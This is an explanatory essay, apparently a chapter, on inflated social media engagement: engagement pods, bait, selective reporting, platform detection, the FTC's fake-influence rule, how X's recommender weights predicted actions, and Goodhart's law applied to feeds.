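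Engagement pods could plausibly produce some real increase, though, because Instagram gives more exposure to posts with high engagement and may show a post to the followers of people who commented on it. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) describes the same incentive on social media generally, where people buy or trade popularity to get exposure because platforms favour popular posts. A pod could therefore bring new viewers to a brand, and their value would depend on who they are.

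Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar tried to measure that value. They studied six general pods, which accepted posts on any subject, and three topic pods, for fitness and health, fashion and beauty, and travel and food. A brand selling vegan burgers wants to reach people interested in vegan food, so they asked how closely the interests of the people commenting matched those of the influencer. They used a language model to turn the hashtags in each person's posts into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. In another version they used photos and captions. For each of 8,507 influencers, they compared three groups: pod members who had to comment, an ordinary user who had chosen to comment, and Instagram users picked at random. The share of normal value that a pod comment provides is then

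(pod similarity − random similarity) ÷ (ordinary similarity − random similarity).

If ordinary commenters had a similarity of 0.60, random users 0.40 and pod members 0.42, the share would be (0.42 − 0.40) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40), or 10%. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar estimated shares of 3–18% for general pods and 60–85% for topic pods. An advertiser that pays full price for a general pod's engagement gets very little for the money, while one that pays for a fitness pod's comments on a fitness post gets most of what it expected. The researchers think topic pods might even benefit everyone involved, because influencers otherwise have too little reason to promote one another's work.

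These percentages measure shared interests, and nobody checked whether the extra viewers bought anything. A fitness influencer who comments on 50 posts a week to satisfy a pod's rules is probably less likely to buy a protein bar than a fan who comments once, so 60–85% may be too high.

### Bait

Engagement bait draws responses from people who have not agreed in advance to give them. A post may ask viewers to comment "yes" if they love their mother, offer a phone to someone who tags three friends, or make an absurd claim about how to cook pasta so that people will correct it. The responses come from real people and would pass any check of who made them, but they have little to do with the product.

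In the Coca-Cola experiment by John and colleagues, small payments persuaded more people to click "like" without improving their opinion of the brand. A giveaway works in much the same way, but offers a small chance of a prize instead of a small payment. The choice of prize probably affects who enters. A year's supply of the brand's own coffee will mostly attract coffee drinkers, whereas a phone will attract almost anyone. Sellers of fake engagement also use giveaways. Three of the Telegram channels in *DarkGram* posted 480 of them, featuring influencers with large followings.

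Provocation can raise engagement rates because most engagement totals include hostile responses, such as shares that mock a post. Tucker's findings on outrageous advertisements suggest that this kind of engagement can harm the brand.

Engagement bait is hard to define precisely because good marketing also invites a response. A food brand that asks followers how they use its sauce is prompting comments, but the answers are about the sauce and may be useful to other customers. In December 2017, Facebook began demoting posts that pressed people to vote, react, share, tag or comment, but it exempted appeals such as requests for help finding a missing child.

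### Selective reporting and platform errors

A marketer can raise a reported engagement rate without gaining any interactions. The simplest way is to choose the denominator after seeing the results. The post in the opening section had a rate of 1.8%, 3.0% or 4.5%, depending on the denominator, and an influencer looking for work has an obvious reason to quote 4.5% without saying how it was calculated.

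Leaving out weak posts also inflates the rate. Suppose a campaign has five posts that reach 20,000 people each and receive 900, 500, 240, 200 and 160 interactions. The campaign's rate is 2,000 ÷ 100,000, or 2.0%. A report that covers only the two best posts as "highlights" would give 1,400 ÷ 40,000, or 3.5%. Brands can prevent both tricks by agreeing on the formula before the campaign starts and asking for the raw counts of every post.

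Advertisers have less protection when the platform itself makes the mistake. In September 2016, Facebook disclosed that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos for about two years. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, rather than by everyone who started the video, so the calculation left out people who quickly scrolled past.

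Suppose that 1,000 people start a video, 600 watch for ten seconds and 400 leave after one second. The total is 6,400 seconds, so the true average is 6.4 seconds. Dividing by only the 600 people who watched past three seconds gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. The advertising group Publicis told clients that Facebook estimated the actual error was probably between 60% and 80%. Since only the denominator was wrong, an error of that size implies that about 38% to 44% of people had left within three seconds.

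Advertisers sued, alleging that the error was between 150% and 900%, which would mean that 60% to 90% of people had left that quickly. They also alleged that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year before disclosing it, and argued that the inflated figures had led them to buy more video advertising and pay more for it. Facebook rejected the claims and said the error had not affected what it charged. In 2019, it agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. An advertiser who saw only the average could not have discovered the error.

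### How platforms look for false engagement

Platforms try to stop fake accounts at registration. In the NATO centre's test, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts the researchers created automatically, but TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X let some through.

Platforms then look for accounts that behave too much alike. Their software records which accounts liked which posts and when, then searches for groups that repeatedly acted together, since a single match could easily be coincidence. Two hundred strangers are very unlikely to like the same thirty obscure posts, each time within a few minutes of one another. In 2020, Weerasinghe and colleagues credited this method for YouTube's success against automated engagement. The later NATO test, in which more than half of the bought interactions on YouTube were still there after four weeks, suggests that sellers have since adapted.

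Some services inflate engagement by using their members' real accounts to like posts, spreading each account's activity over a long period. Searching for simultaneous likes doesn't work well against these services, though blocking the IP addresses they use has helped. Neither method catches engagement pods, whose members type the comments themselves on their own phones.

Weerasinghe and colleagues trained software to recognise pod posts by their comments. The most useful clue was vague praise, such as "great shot", that could apply to any picture. For pods that required both likes and comments, the software had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would score a random pod post higher than a random ordinary post 94% of the time. It caught 87% of pod posts and wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary posts.

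That error rate is a serious problem if most posts are honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts have been in pods. The software would flag 435 of them, but it would also flag 1,330 of the 9,500 honest posts, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be honest. The researchers deliberately tested it on honest posts with about as much engagement as the pod posts, so it might do better on a more typical sample. Even so, a platform could hardly suspend people on this evidence alone.

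Vague praise is also becoming a less reliable sign of a fake comment. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found in its analysis for the NATO centre's study that newer fake accounts use AI to write comments that fit the post, in several languages, and place them in real conversations.

Reporting suspicious accounts seems to achieve little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts they had found, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed 2.5%. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity only from those posts. Platforms may protect advertisements more closely. When the researchers bought comments for paid posts, almost none appeared on Facebook or TikTok, though on Instagram the sellers delivered more than three times as many as ordered.

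### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

In August 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024), which enforces US consumer protection law, published a rule against fake reviews that also covers "fake indicators of social media influence". Indicators include followers, views, likes, saves, shares and comments. They are fake if they come from bots, accounts that don't belong to a real person, hijacked accounts or accounts that use someone's personal details without consent. The definition also covers any others that "do not reflect a real individual's or entity's activities, opinions, findings, or experiences".

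The FTC's rule on fake indicators of influence applies to both sellers and buyers. A buyer breaks it if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake and the indicators materially misrepresent the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose. The FTC added the condition about knowledge after businesses objected that someone could break the rule unknowingly. It accepted that a person might pay for what they believed was a promotional campaign and receive only fake followers. It also made clear that a brand is not liable merely for hiring an influencer who turns out to have fake followers.

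The 600 interactions in the example would clearly fall under the rule if they came from bots. Giveaways are less clearly covered. A consumer group asked the FTC to cover all purchased engagement, including engagement from real accounts, but the FTC declined because incentives are not always deceptive. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar think pods do not directly fall under the rule either. A case against pods looks difficult given the FTC's answer on incentives. A prosecutor might argue that a compulsory comment does not reflect anyone's opinion, but it does reflect a real person's activity. The rule's section on fake indicators does not address quoting a rate based on the most flattering of three denominators, although other laws against deception might.

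The rule took effect in October 2024, and the FTC sent its first public round of warnings on 22 December 2025, to ten companies it did not name. The template letter lists buying or selling fake indicators among the prohibited practices, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*, from the law firm Kelley Drye. But the conduct that another law firm, KJK, describes from the letters in *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) concerns reviews, such as paying employees to obtain five-star ratings from friends and family. The complaint that the Department of Justice filed in May 2026 against Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business with no technicians, also concerns reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. A fake review misleads a customer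 directly, and it may be easier to prove who wrote it than who ordered a batch of likes.

Platforms can act against inflated engagement without going to court. X pays some creators a share of its revenue, which gives them a reason to collect interactions by any means available. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X began using its AI system, Grok, to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the payment programme. Later that month, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). In October, it added a test of whether a human runs a suspicious profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). By comparison, the NATO centre's researchers received interactions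 from 30,011 fake accounts after one small set of purchases across seven platforms. The test should stop many bots, but pod members would pass it easily because they are human.

### How much engagement is fake

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much engagement is inflated. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, who observed pods from the inside, still say the number of influencers in them is difficult to estimate, because pods are meant to produce comments that look natural. They quote an estimate that exaggerated influence wasted 15% of spending on influencers, but cite Wikipedia for it. The same percentage appeared in a 2019 report from Cheq, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud. Fifteen percent of the $31 billion that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar give for spending on influencers in 2023 would be nearly $4.7 billion.

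Detection errors can easily produce a number of that size. The software that Weerasinghe and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 14% of the honest posts in their test. If someone ran it on similar posts that had never been in a pod and counted every flagged post as fraudulent, they would report a fraud rate of about 14%.

Companies that sell detection, such as Cheq and Cyabra, benefit from high estimates of fake engagement. To a lesser extent, so does a marketing team that needs to explain why a popular campaign sold nothing. Influencers and platforms benefit from low estimates because both sell access to an audience. Platforms also publicise how many fake accounts they have removed, but a rising number could mean either that detection has improved or that fraud has increased. The NATO centre's tests avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers bought the interactions themselves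 and knew that every one was fake. The results show how many of the purchased interactions remain on each platform, but not how many other people are buying them.

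## How a recommender system learns from interactions

A bought like can mislead the platform as well as the brand that pays for the post, because the platform's recommender system may be trained on it. Most platforms keep the details of these systems private. Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, calls X's ranking system the only major one on social media whose owner has published the code, so X is a good place to start.

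### From millions of posts to one feed

The documentation that X (2026) released with the code in May describes how it builds its "For You" feed. When someone opens the app, X's software fetches their recent interactions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and some from the rest of the platform. The rest of the platform holds too many posts to examine closely, so the software narrows them down with a quick calculation.

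One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for football and one for cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.2) and a post about a cup final at (0.8, 0.1) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A recipe at (0.1, 0.9) gives only 0.27, so the football post is more likely to become a candidate. Real lists are longer (256 numbers in the small model that X released for others to try), and nobody labels the numbers "football" or "cooking". The networks learn useful values from past interactions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this two-network design the standard one today.

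*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that Twitter, as X was then called, gathered about 1,500 candidate posts per request in 2023, roughly half of them from followed accounts. The current figure is a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to read the code that X released in August 2026. Bought likes may help a post at this stage. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a post's 1st and 32nd likes each open another route to strangers' feeds.

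X then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or with keywords that the user has muted. For each remaining post, a larger model predicts the probability that the user will take each of several actions. The May documentation lists 15, including liking, replying, sharing and pausing to read, as well as four negative actions: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software combines the predictions into a score, adjusts it, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam, violent images and posts that their authors have since deleted. In the August code, 50 posts reach this filter and 35 appear in the feed, so the other 15 can replace any that are removed.

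The platform then logs what the user does and uses the log to retrain the model. Each time a post appears on a screen, the log can include who saw it, what they had done before and, for every action, a 1 if they took it or a 0 if they did not. A common training method gives each prediction a penalty of −ln(p) if the action happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't, where p is the predicted probability. The software then adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

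Suppose 1,000 similar users saw the same post and 20 replied. The average penalty is 0.149 if the model predicts a reply probability of 0.10 for every user, and 0.126 if it predicts 0.002. It is lowest, at 0.098, if the model predicts 0.02, the share who replied. Training therefore moves the model's predictions toward how often people respond, and the penalty is the same whether or not replying benefited them.

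### Turning predictions into a score

X and many other platforms combine the predictions with a weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will take action k, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each action is worth.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and the feed has to order two posts.

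| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Engagement rate by impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 | 5.0% |

Post B ranks first, although the user is more than three times as likely to like Post A. The last column shows what a marketer would record if everyone who saw the posts had these probabilities. In 1,000 impressions, Post A would get 102 interactions and Post B 50, so the marketer would conclude that Post A had done twice as well.

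An engagement rate by impressions equals the average score when every weight is 1 and the predictions are accurate. Whether Post A or Post B ranks higher depends on the weight of a reply, and they tie when that weight is 0.07 ÷ 0.018, or about 3.9. The ratio was close to that at the restaurant chain where a comment was worth about $41 and a like about $10. With a weight of 4, Post B would lead by only 0.110 to 0.108. The restaurant chain based its ratio on what customers spent. A platform that gives replies a weight of 10 also needs a reason for that number, as does a marketer who gives every interaction a weight of 1, though few marketers think of equal weighting as a choice.

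A weighted sum also lets one action make up for the lack of another. A post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.25 and rank above Post B. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it favours unreliable news sources, which draw more of their engagement from quick reactions. Among tweets in their data with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on those linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% on those linking to high-credibility sites. They treat a reply as a sign of thought, which seems generous because some replies, such as one-word insults, take little thought.

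X adjusts the score after adding it up. In the August code, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.625 if a better-scoring post by the same author is already in the list. If both applied to Post B, its score would fall from 0.23 to about 0.108, and Post A would rank first. X's documentation describes the system as free of hand-engineered features and most rules of thumb. The model may well learn without them, but people at X still chose these multipliers and the weights.

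### How platforms chose their signals

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. In 2012, the company switched to favouring watch time because misleading titles and thumbnails were attracting clicks to videos that people soon abandoned. Suppose 10% of people shown one video click on it and watch for 30 seconds on average, while 4% of people shown another click on it and watch for five minutes on average. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by watch time, because its expected watch time per showing is 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds, compared with 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds for the first.

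In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations between friends and family, over passive viewing, and that people would probably spend less time on the site as a result. Under an internal points system that leaked in 2021, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a substantial comment for 30.

Twitter's code release in March 2023 included a file of weights. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed the file and called the formula "Very similar to MSI for FB", meaning Facebook's meaningful social interactions. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes Allen and gives the weight of a reply as 27 times that of a retweet. Later accounts give 13.5. Twitter may have changed the number, since the Knight First Amendment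 Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the company updated the file soon after release. Or someone may have compared replies with likes by mistake, because 13.5 is exactly 27 times the weight of a like.

X published a newer system in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised to update the public code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May documentation gave the formula without the weights. X published the weights in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares the 2023 weights that Partridge lists with the August weights that Social Media Today reported.

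| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | Not reported |
| Follow the author | Not reported | 4 |
| Copy the link to the post | Not reported | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74 (shared with mutes and blocks) | −43 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The negative weights are the biggest difference from an engagement rate, which does not account for people who asked to see less of a brand.

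*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have already taken it. Social Media Today presents the weights as points per action, which wrongly implies that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). Dividing all the August weights by 0.5 puts them on the scale used for Posts A and B, with 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −468 for a report. If the user had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting Post B, X would subtract 468 × 0.0005 = 0.234 from the post's score, which would drop from 0.23 to slightly below zero. A user with almost no chance of reporting it could still see it near the top of the feed.

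Some weights are large mainly because the actions are rare, according to a comment in X's code. Li and Gao's data allow a rough check. Their 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election received an average of 39.35 likes and 3.81 replies each. Multiplying these averages by the August weights gives 19.7 for likes and 19.1 for replies. If X's predictions follow similar frequencies, weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like only makes replies contribute about as much as likes in total. With the 2023 weights, replies would have contributed 51.4, more than two and a half times as much as likes. An engagement rate that counts every interaction equally would mostly reflect likes, which made up about three-quarters of the likes, retweets, replies and quotes in these data. The tweets are political and most are themselves replies, so the proportions elsewhere on X could be quite different.

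X continues to change the weights. By Mick's reading, between August and a release after 24 November, the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore shrank from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

The same release covers a familiar form of engagement bait, posts that push people to reply. X labels these posts and, according to its description of the label, ignores predicted replies when ranking them. With that label, Post B would lose 0.20 of its 0.23. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

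### What Meta, YouTube and TikTok disclose

Other platforms name some of their signals without giving current weights. Cooper and Arnao of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute summarised several of them in March 2025. Facebook and Instagram predict how likely a user is to tap, watch or otherwise respond to a post, with different calculations for different formats, such as stories and ordinary posts. TikTok predicts likes, comments and viewing, with the broader aims of increasing time in the app and keeping people using it over the long run. In a 2021 description of its recommendations, YouTube listed clicks, watch time, shares, likes, dislikes and survey answers.

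These descriptions show that all of the companies rank posts at least partly by predicted interactions, but are too vague for an outsider to work out whether Post A or Post B would come first on Instagram. A marketer who wants to know what raises a post's rank on Instagram can only compare the reach of different posts, and reach also depends on the time of day, the audience and what else people posted.

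Even X's disclosures have limits. Several Slashdot readers objected that outsiders cannot check whether X runs the code it publishes. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, questions how much the code clarifies when the role of X's AI model, Grok, remains unclear. Much of a feed's behaviour comes from what the model has learned from users' interactions, which the formula does not reveal. The published weights are still far more informative than a list of signals, since they show how much X valued each signal relative to the others.

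### What the logs leave out

Every system described here trains on records of what people did with the posts they saw, so the largest gap in the data is the posts they did not see. Suppose the football fan in the earlier example would also enjoy recipes but has never seen one on the platform. The log contains no interactions with recipes, which looks the same as a lack of interest. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. It tends to sustain itself, because a model that predicts no interest will not recommend recipes, and the interactions that would correct the prediction are then never recorded.

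Platforms can reduce the problem by occasionally showing posts that the model would rank too low to appear. X's August code could lift one post from a little-known author to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. This provides some evidence about new posts, but most of the feed's 35 places still go to posts the model already predicts will do well.

The position of a post also distorts the record, because people pay more attention to the top of a feed. Suppose two posts each appear in 1,000 feeds. One is in first place, where 900 people look at it and 30 like it. The other is in tenth place, where 400 look at it and 20 like it. The logged like rates are 3% and 2%, but among people who looked, they are 3.3% and 5%. A platform can correct for this by estimating how many people look at each place, which it can do by randomly swapping posts for a small share of users.

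The reasons for an interaction are harder to recover. A user may reply to a post to thank the author, correct a mistake or start a fight, but each reply is recorded as the same 1 in the reply column. People also like some posts because many others already have, which De Pasquale and colleagues call conformity bias. Bought likes could therefore prompt real ones. Software could judge the tone of replies from their text, but a like has no text, and time spent on a post is just as ambiguous. In August, X's score added 0.004 for each second that the model predicted the user would spend on a post, whether out of enjoyment or disbelief.

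An ordinary log also doesn't record regret. Cooper and Arnao compare a recommender to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, unaware that the guest is trying to eat less. If someone stays up until two in the morning watching videos, the log records hours of favourable data but not that they went to work tired the next day. Users can object with the "not interested" button, but it applies to one post at a time, and they may not mind any single video. Measuring how often people regret what they watch requires data other than clicks and viewing time.

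People who leave the platform disappear from the data. Suppose that 80 of a feed's 100 users like quarrelsome posts 10% of the time and the other 20 like them 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 8.2%. If those 20 get tired of the quarrels and delete their accounts, the rate rises to 10%. This would look like an improvement to a manager watching the average, even though the remaining users enjoy quarrelsome posts no more than before. A model that predicts for each person separately avoids mixing up the two groups, but the departures don't lower its measured accuracy, because it no longer makes predictions for the users who left.

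TikTok's interest in continued use is a partial remedy, because it gives the company a reason to count the users who leave. Linking a user's departure to particular posts is much harder, since that person may have seen thousands before leaving. Cooper and Arnao suspect that some people stay off social media because all the main platforms offer much the same kind of feed. Any such people would be missing from the logs.

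## Why optimising a proxy can separate it from its target

If quarrelsome posts drive some users off a platform, the interaction rate among those who stay goes up, so the proxy improves while its target gets worse. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, quotes his observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim for, which is the proxy in the terms used here.)

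Goodhart's law does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect both campaigns and feeds, but some do more damage than others.

### The regressional case in numbers

No proxy matches its target exactly, so picking the highest-scoring items selects partly for value and partly for error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional case and model it as proxy = value + noise.

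Suppose that value and noise are independent and follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One item scores 4. Its value and its noise must add up to 4, and since they follow the same distribution, there is no reason to expect either to be larger. The item's expected value is therefore only 2. More generally, for normal distributions with a mean of 0,

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise).

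If the noise had a variance of 3, the same item would have an expected value of 1.

A brand that repeats the most engaging of its ten campaigns will usually get less engagement the second time, because part of the first result came from luck, such as a slow news day, that won't repeat. Similarly, a feed that picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates will tend to pick posts whose appeal the model overestimated.

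*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four problems to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example, the designer would halve every score. This makes the forecasts accurate on average but doesn't change the order of the items, so the designer still picks the same ones. The correction changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. A post with 8 likes from 20 viewers has a higher rate than one with 3,000 likes from 10,000 viewers, but its rate needs a much larger correction.

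*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. That seems right, since the relationship between proxy and target does not collapse in this case. The proxy was imperfect from the start, and a higher score still means a higher expected value. The regressional case alone is a reason to expect less from the highest-scoring option, but not to stop using the proxy.

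This reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that with normal distributions like these, the correlation between score and value fades among the highest scores, but the expected value keeps rising. They call this benign. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the correlation turns negative among the top scores if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value's. Extreme results are rare under a power law, but much more common than under a bell curve.

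Suppose the noise in the proxy is usually between −2 and 2 but occasionally reaches 50. The items ranked highest will be those with noise of 50, and if the noise is unrelated to value, their value will be about average. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which large noise tends to accompany low value, so pushing the proxy higher drives the value down to its minimum. Outrage might work this way in a feed, if whatever makes a post spread also makes it unpleasant to read. Whether real engagement data have such tails is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common they are.

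### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

An extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship with the target. Suppose that watching videos for t hours a day gives a user a benefit of 4t − t². One hour is worth 3 and two hours are worth 4, but four hours are worth nothing. A designer whose users had all watched for an hour or less would see benefit rise in nearly a straight line, and might expect four hours to be worth 12. Similarly, in Tucker's study of video advertisements, extra views stopped bringing any benefit beyond a certain point. Few campaigns reached that point, so a marketer who had studied only the others could reasonably have concluded that more views were always better.

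Causal failures occur when someone raises the proxy by some means other than raising the target. The payments for clicking "like" in the Coca-Cola experiment by John and colleagues are an example. A video service could make the same mistake with autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. People who enjoy the service may well watch more videos in a row, but autoplay can raise that number without making anyone enjoy the videos more.

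Software can also learn this mistake from data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to score written answers. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the model may learn to reward length, and choosing the answers it scores highest will then yield longer answers that are no better. A recommender that learns which features of a post are associated with interactions could make the same mistake.

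In an adversarial failure, someone else with different aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. One is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An influencer who earns $0.20 per interaction and buys 600 fake ones does much the same. In the other version, nobody offers a bounty. For example, a propagandist who knows that a feed favours posts with many replies can order replies to reach more people.

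*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers "adversarial" too broad to be very useful as a category, and the category does cover behaviour that calls for different responses. Someone who buys fake accounts and someone who ends every post with a question both exploit the formula, but a platform can ban only the first without annoying honest users.

The four mechanisms often act together. For example, the influencer with the highest engagement rate on a list of 200 may have had a lucky month, run giveaways and bought some of the likes.

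### Users who watch more than they want to

The video example assumed that people might watch for four hours even though it did them no good. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled how this could happen even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. Like Cooper and Arnao, they use the comparison with a party host and a bowl of crisps, but they add a bowl of salad, which the host can safely keep refilling.

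In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants to continue.
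- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without thinking.

The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can end the session only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The second phase therefore lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, because they are now getting nothing from the feed and giving up something else. Adding the phases together gives:

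items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows its own weakness and doesn't open the app if the expected net value is negative.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. The platform then steadily increases the moreishness of its content.

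| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The designers see only the middle column, so every change seems to be an improvement until the user suddenly quits. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.91, and the net value there is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

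Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform had kept p at 0 and raised q to about 0.93, perhaps by finding more topics that the user cares about, sessions would also have reached 14 items, but the net value would have been 28 instead of 1. The designers cannot tell from session length alone which of these two changes they have made.

In practice, the same change often affects several quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v in the example is 3 + p, the net value rises from 10 to about 11.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 to 6.2 items, then falls, reaching zero when sessions are almost 20 items long. A designer who checked early on that engagement and welfare rose together, and then relied on engagement, would end up severely reducing welfare, which is an extremal failure.

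Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the content that maximises engagement does not maximise welfare, it must either be more moreish than the content that does, or have a longer span and a lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos, where one short video would have done, is an example of the second case. It wastes the viewer's time without tempting anyone. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

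The relationship between session length and welfare can also vary when the feed stays the same. When p equals q, half of the additional items are wanted on average, so each adds an average of v/2 − W to the user's net value. Long sessions are then better than short ones only if v, the value of a wanted item, is more than twice W, the value of the alternative.

The model treats the reflective self as the judge of what is good for the user, though people also make overly strict plans and are glad to break them. It assumes that users can predict how much a visit will be worth, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. The exit is sudden only because the model covers a single user. A user whose alternative is worth 1.5 rather than 1 would leave when p reached about 0.83, well before the user in the table. A real platform would probably lose people gradually, while the sessions of those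 who stayed kept getting longer.

### Users who never see what they would love

Engagement can mislead designers even if users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that shows a user two items on each visit. The user picks the better one, or neither. Popular items have the same moderate value for everyone, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest.

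Suppose a popular item is worth 1 on average, leaving is worth 0, and a niche item is worth 49 to one user in fifty and −1 to everyone else, with some random variation each time. The niche item's average value across all users is 0. In the model, a user shown two popular items picks one 84% of the time. If the system replaces one with a niche item, a user who isn't a fan of the niche item picks something only 76% of the time.

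A fan will almost always pick the niche item. But engagement counts every pick as 1, so finding a fan raises that person's engagement only from 0.84 to about 1, while the value they get from a visit rises from about 1.9 to 49. Because fans are rare, this small increase can't make up for the losses among everyone else. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, never showing a niche item maximises engagement. The system then never identifies the fans.

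Their alternative is to start with one item of each type and update the estimate of the user's taste after every choice. If the user's choices make it less likely that they are a fan, the system switches to popular items only. The engagement lost under this policy depends on how much weight the platform gives to later visits. If only the current visit counts, the policy loses 10.6% of engagement. If each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, the policy loses only 0.12% and raises the total value to users by about 53%.

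The 53% figure applies in the limit where fans are vanishingly rare and each gains an enormous amount, so it averages huge gains for a few people with small losses for everyone else during the trial period. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, in which the system was not given the values in advance. They tested a similar policy, which showed a mix for a fixed number of visits and then kept to whichever type the user had chosen more often. It again gave up little engagement for a large gain in value when niche items appealed to few people and the platform gave weight to future outcomes.

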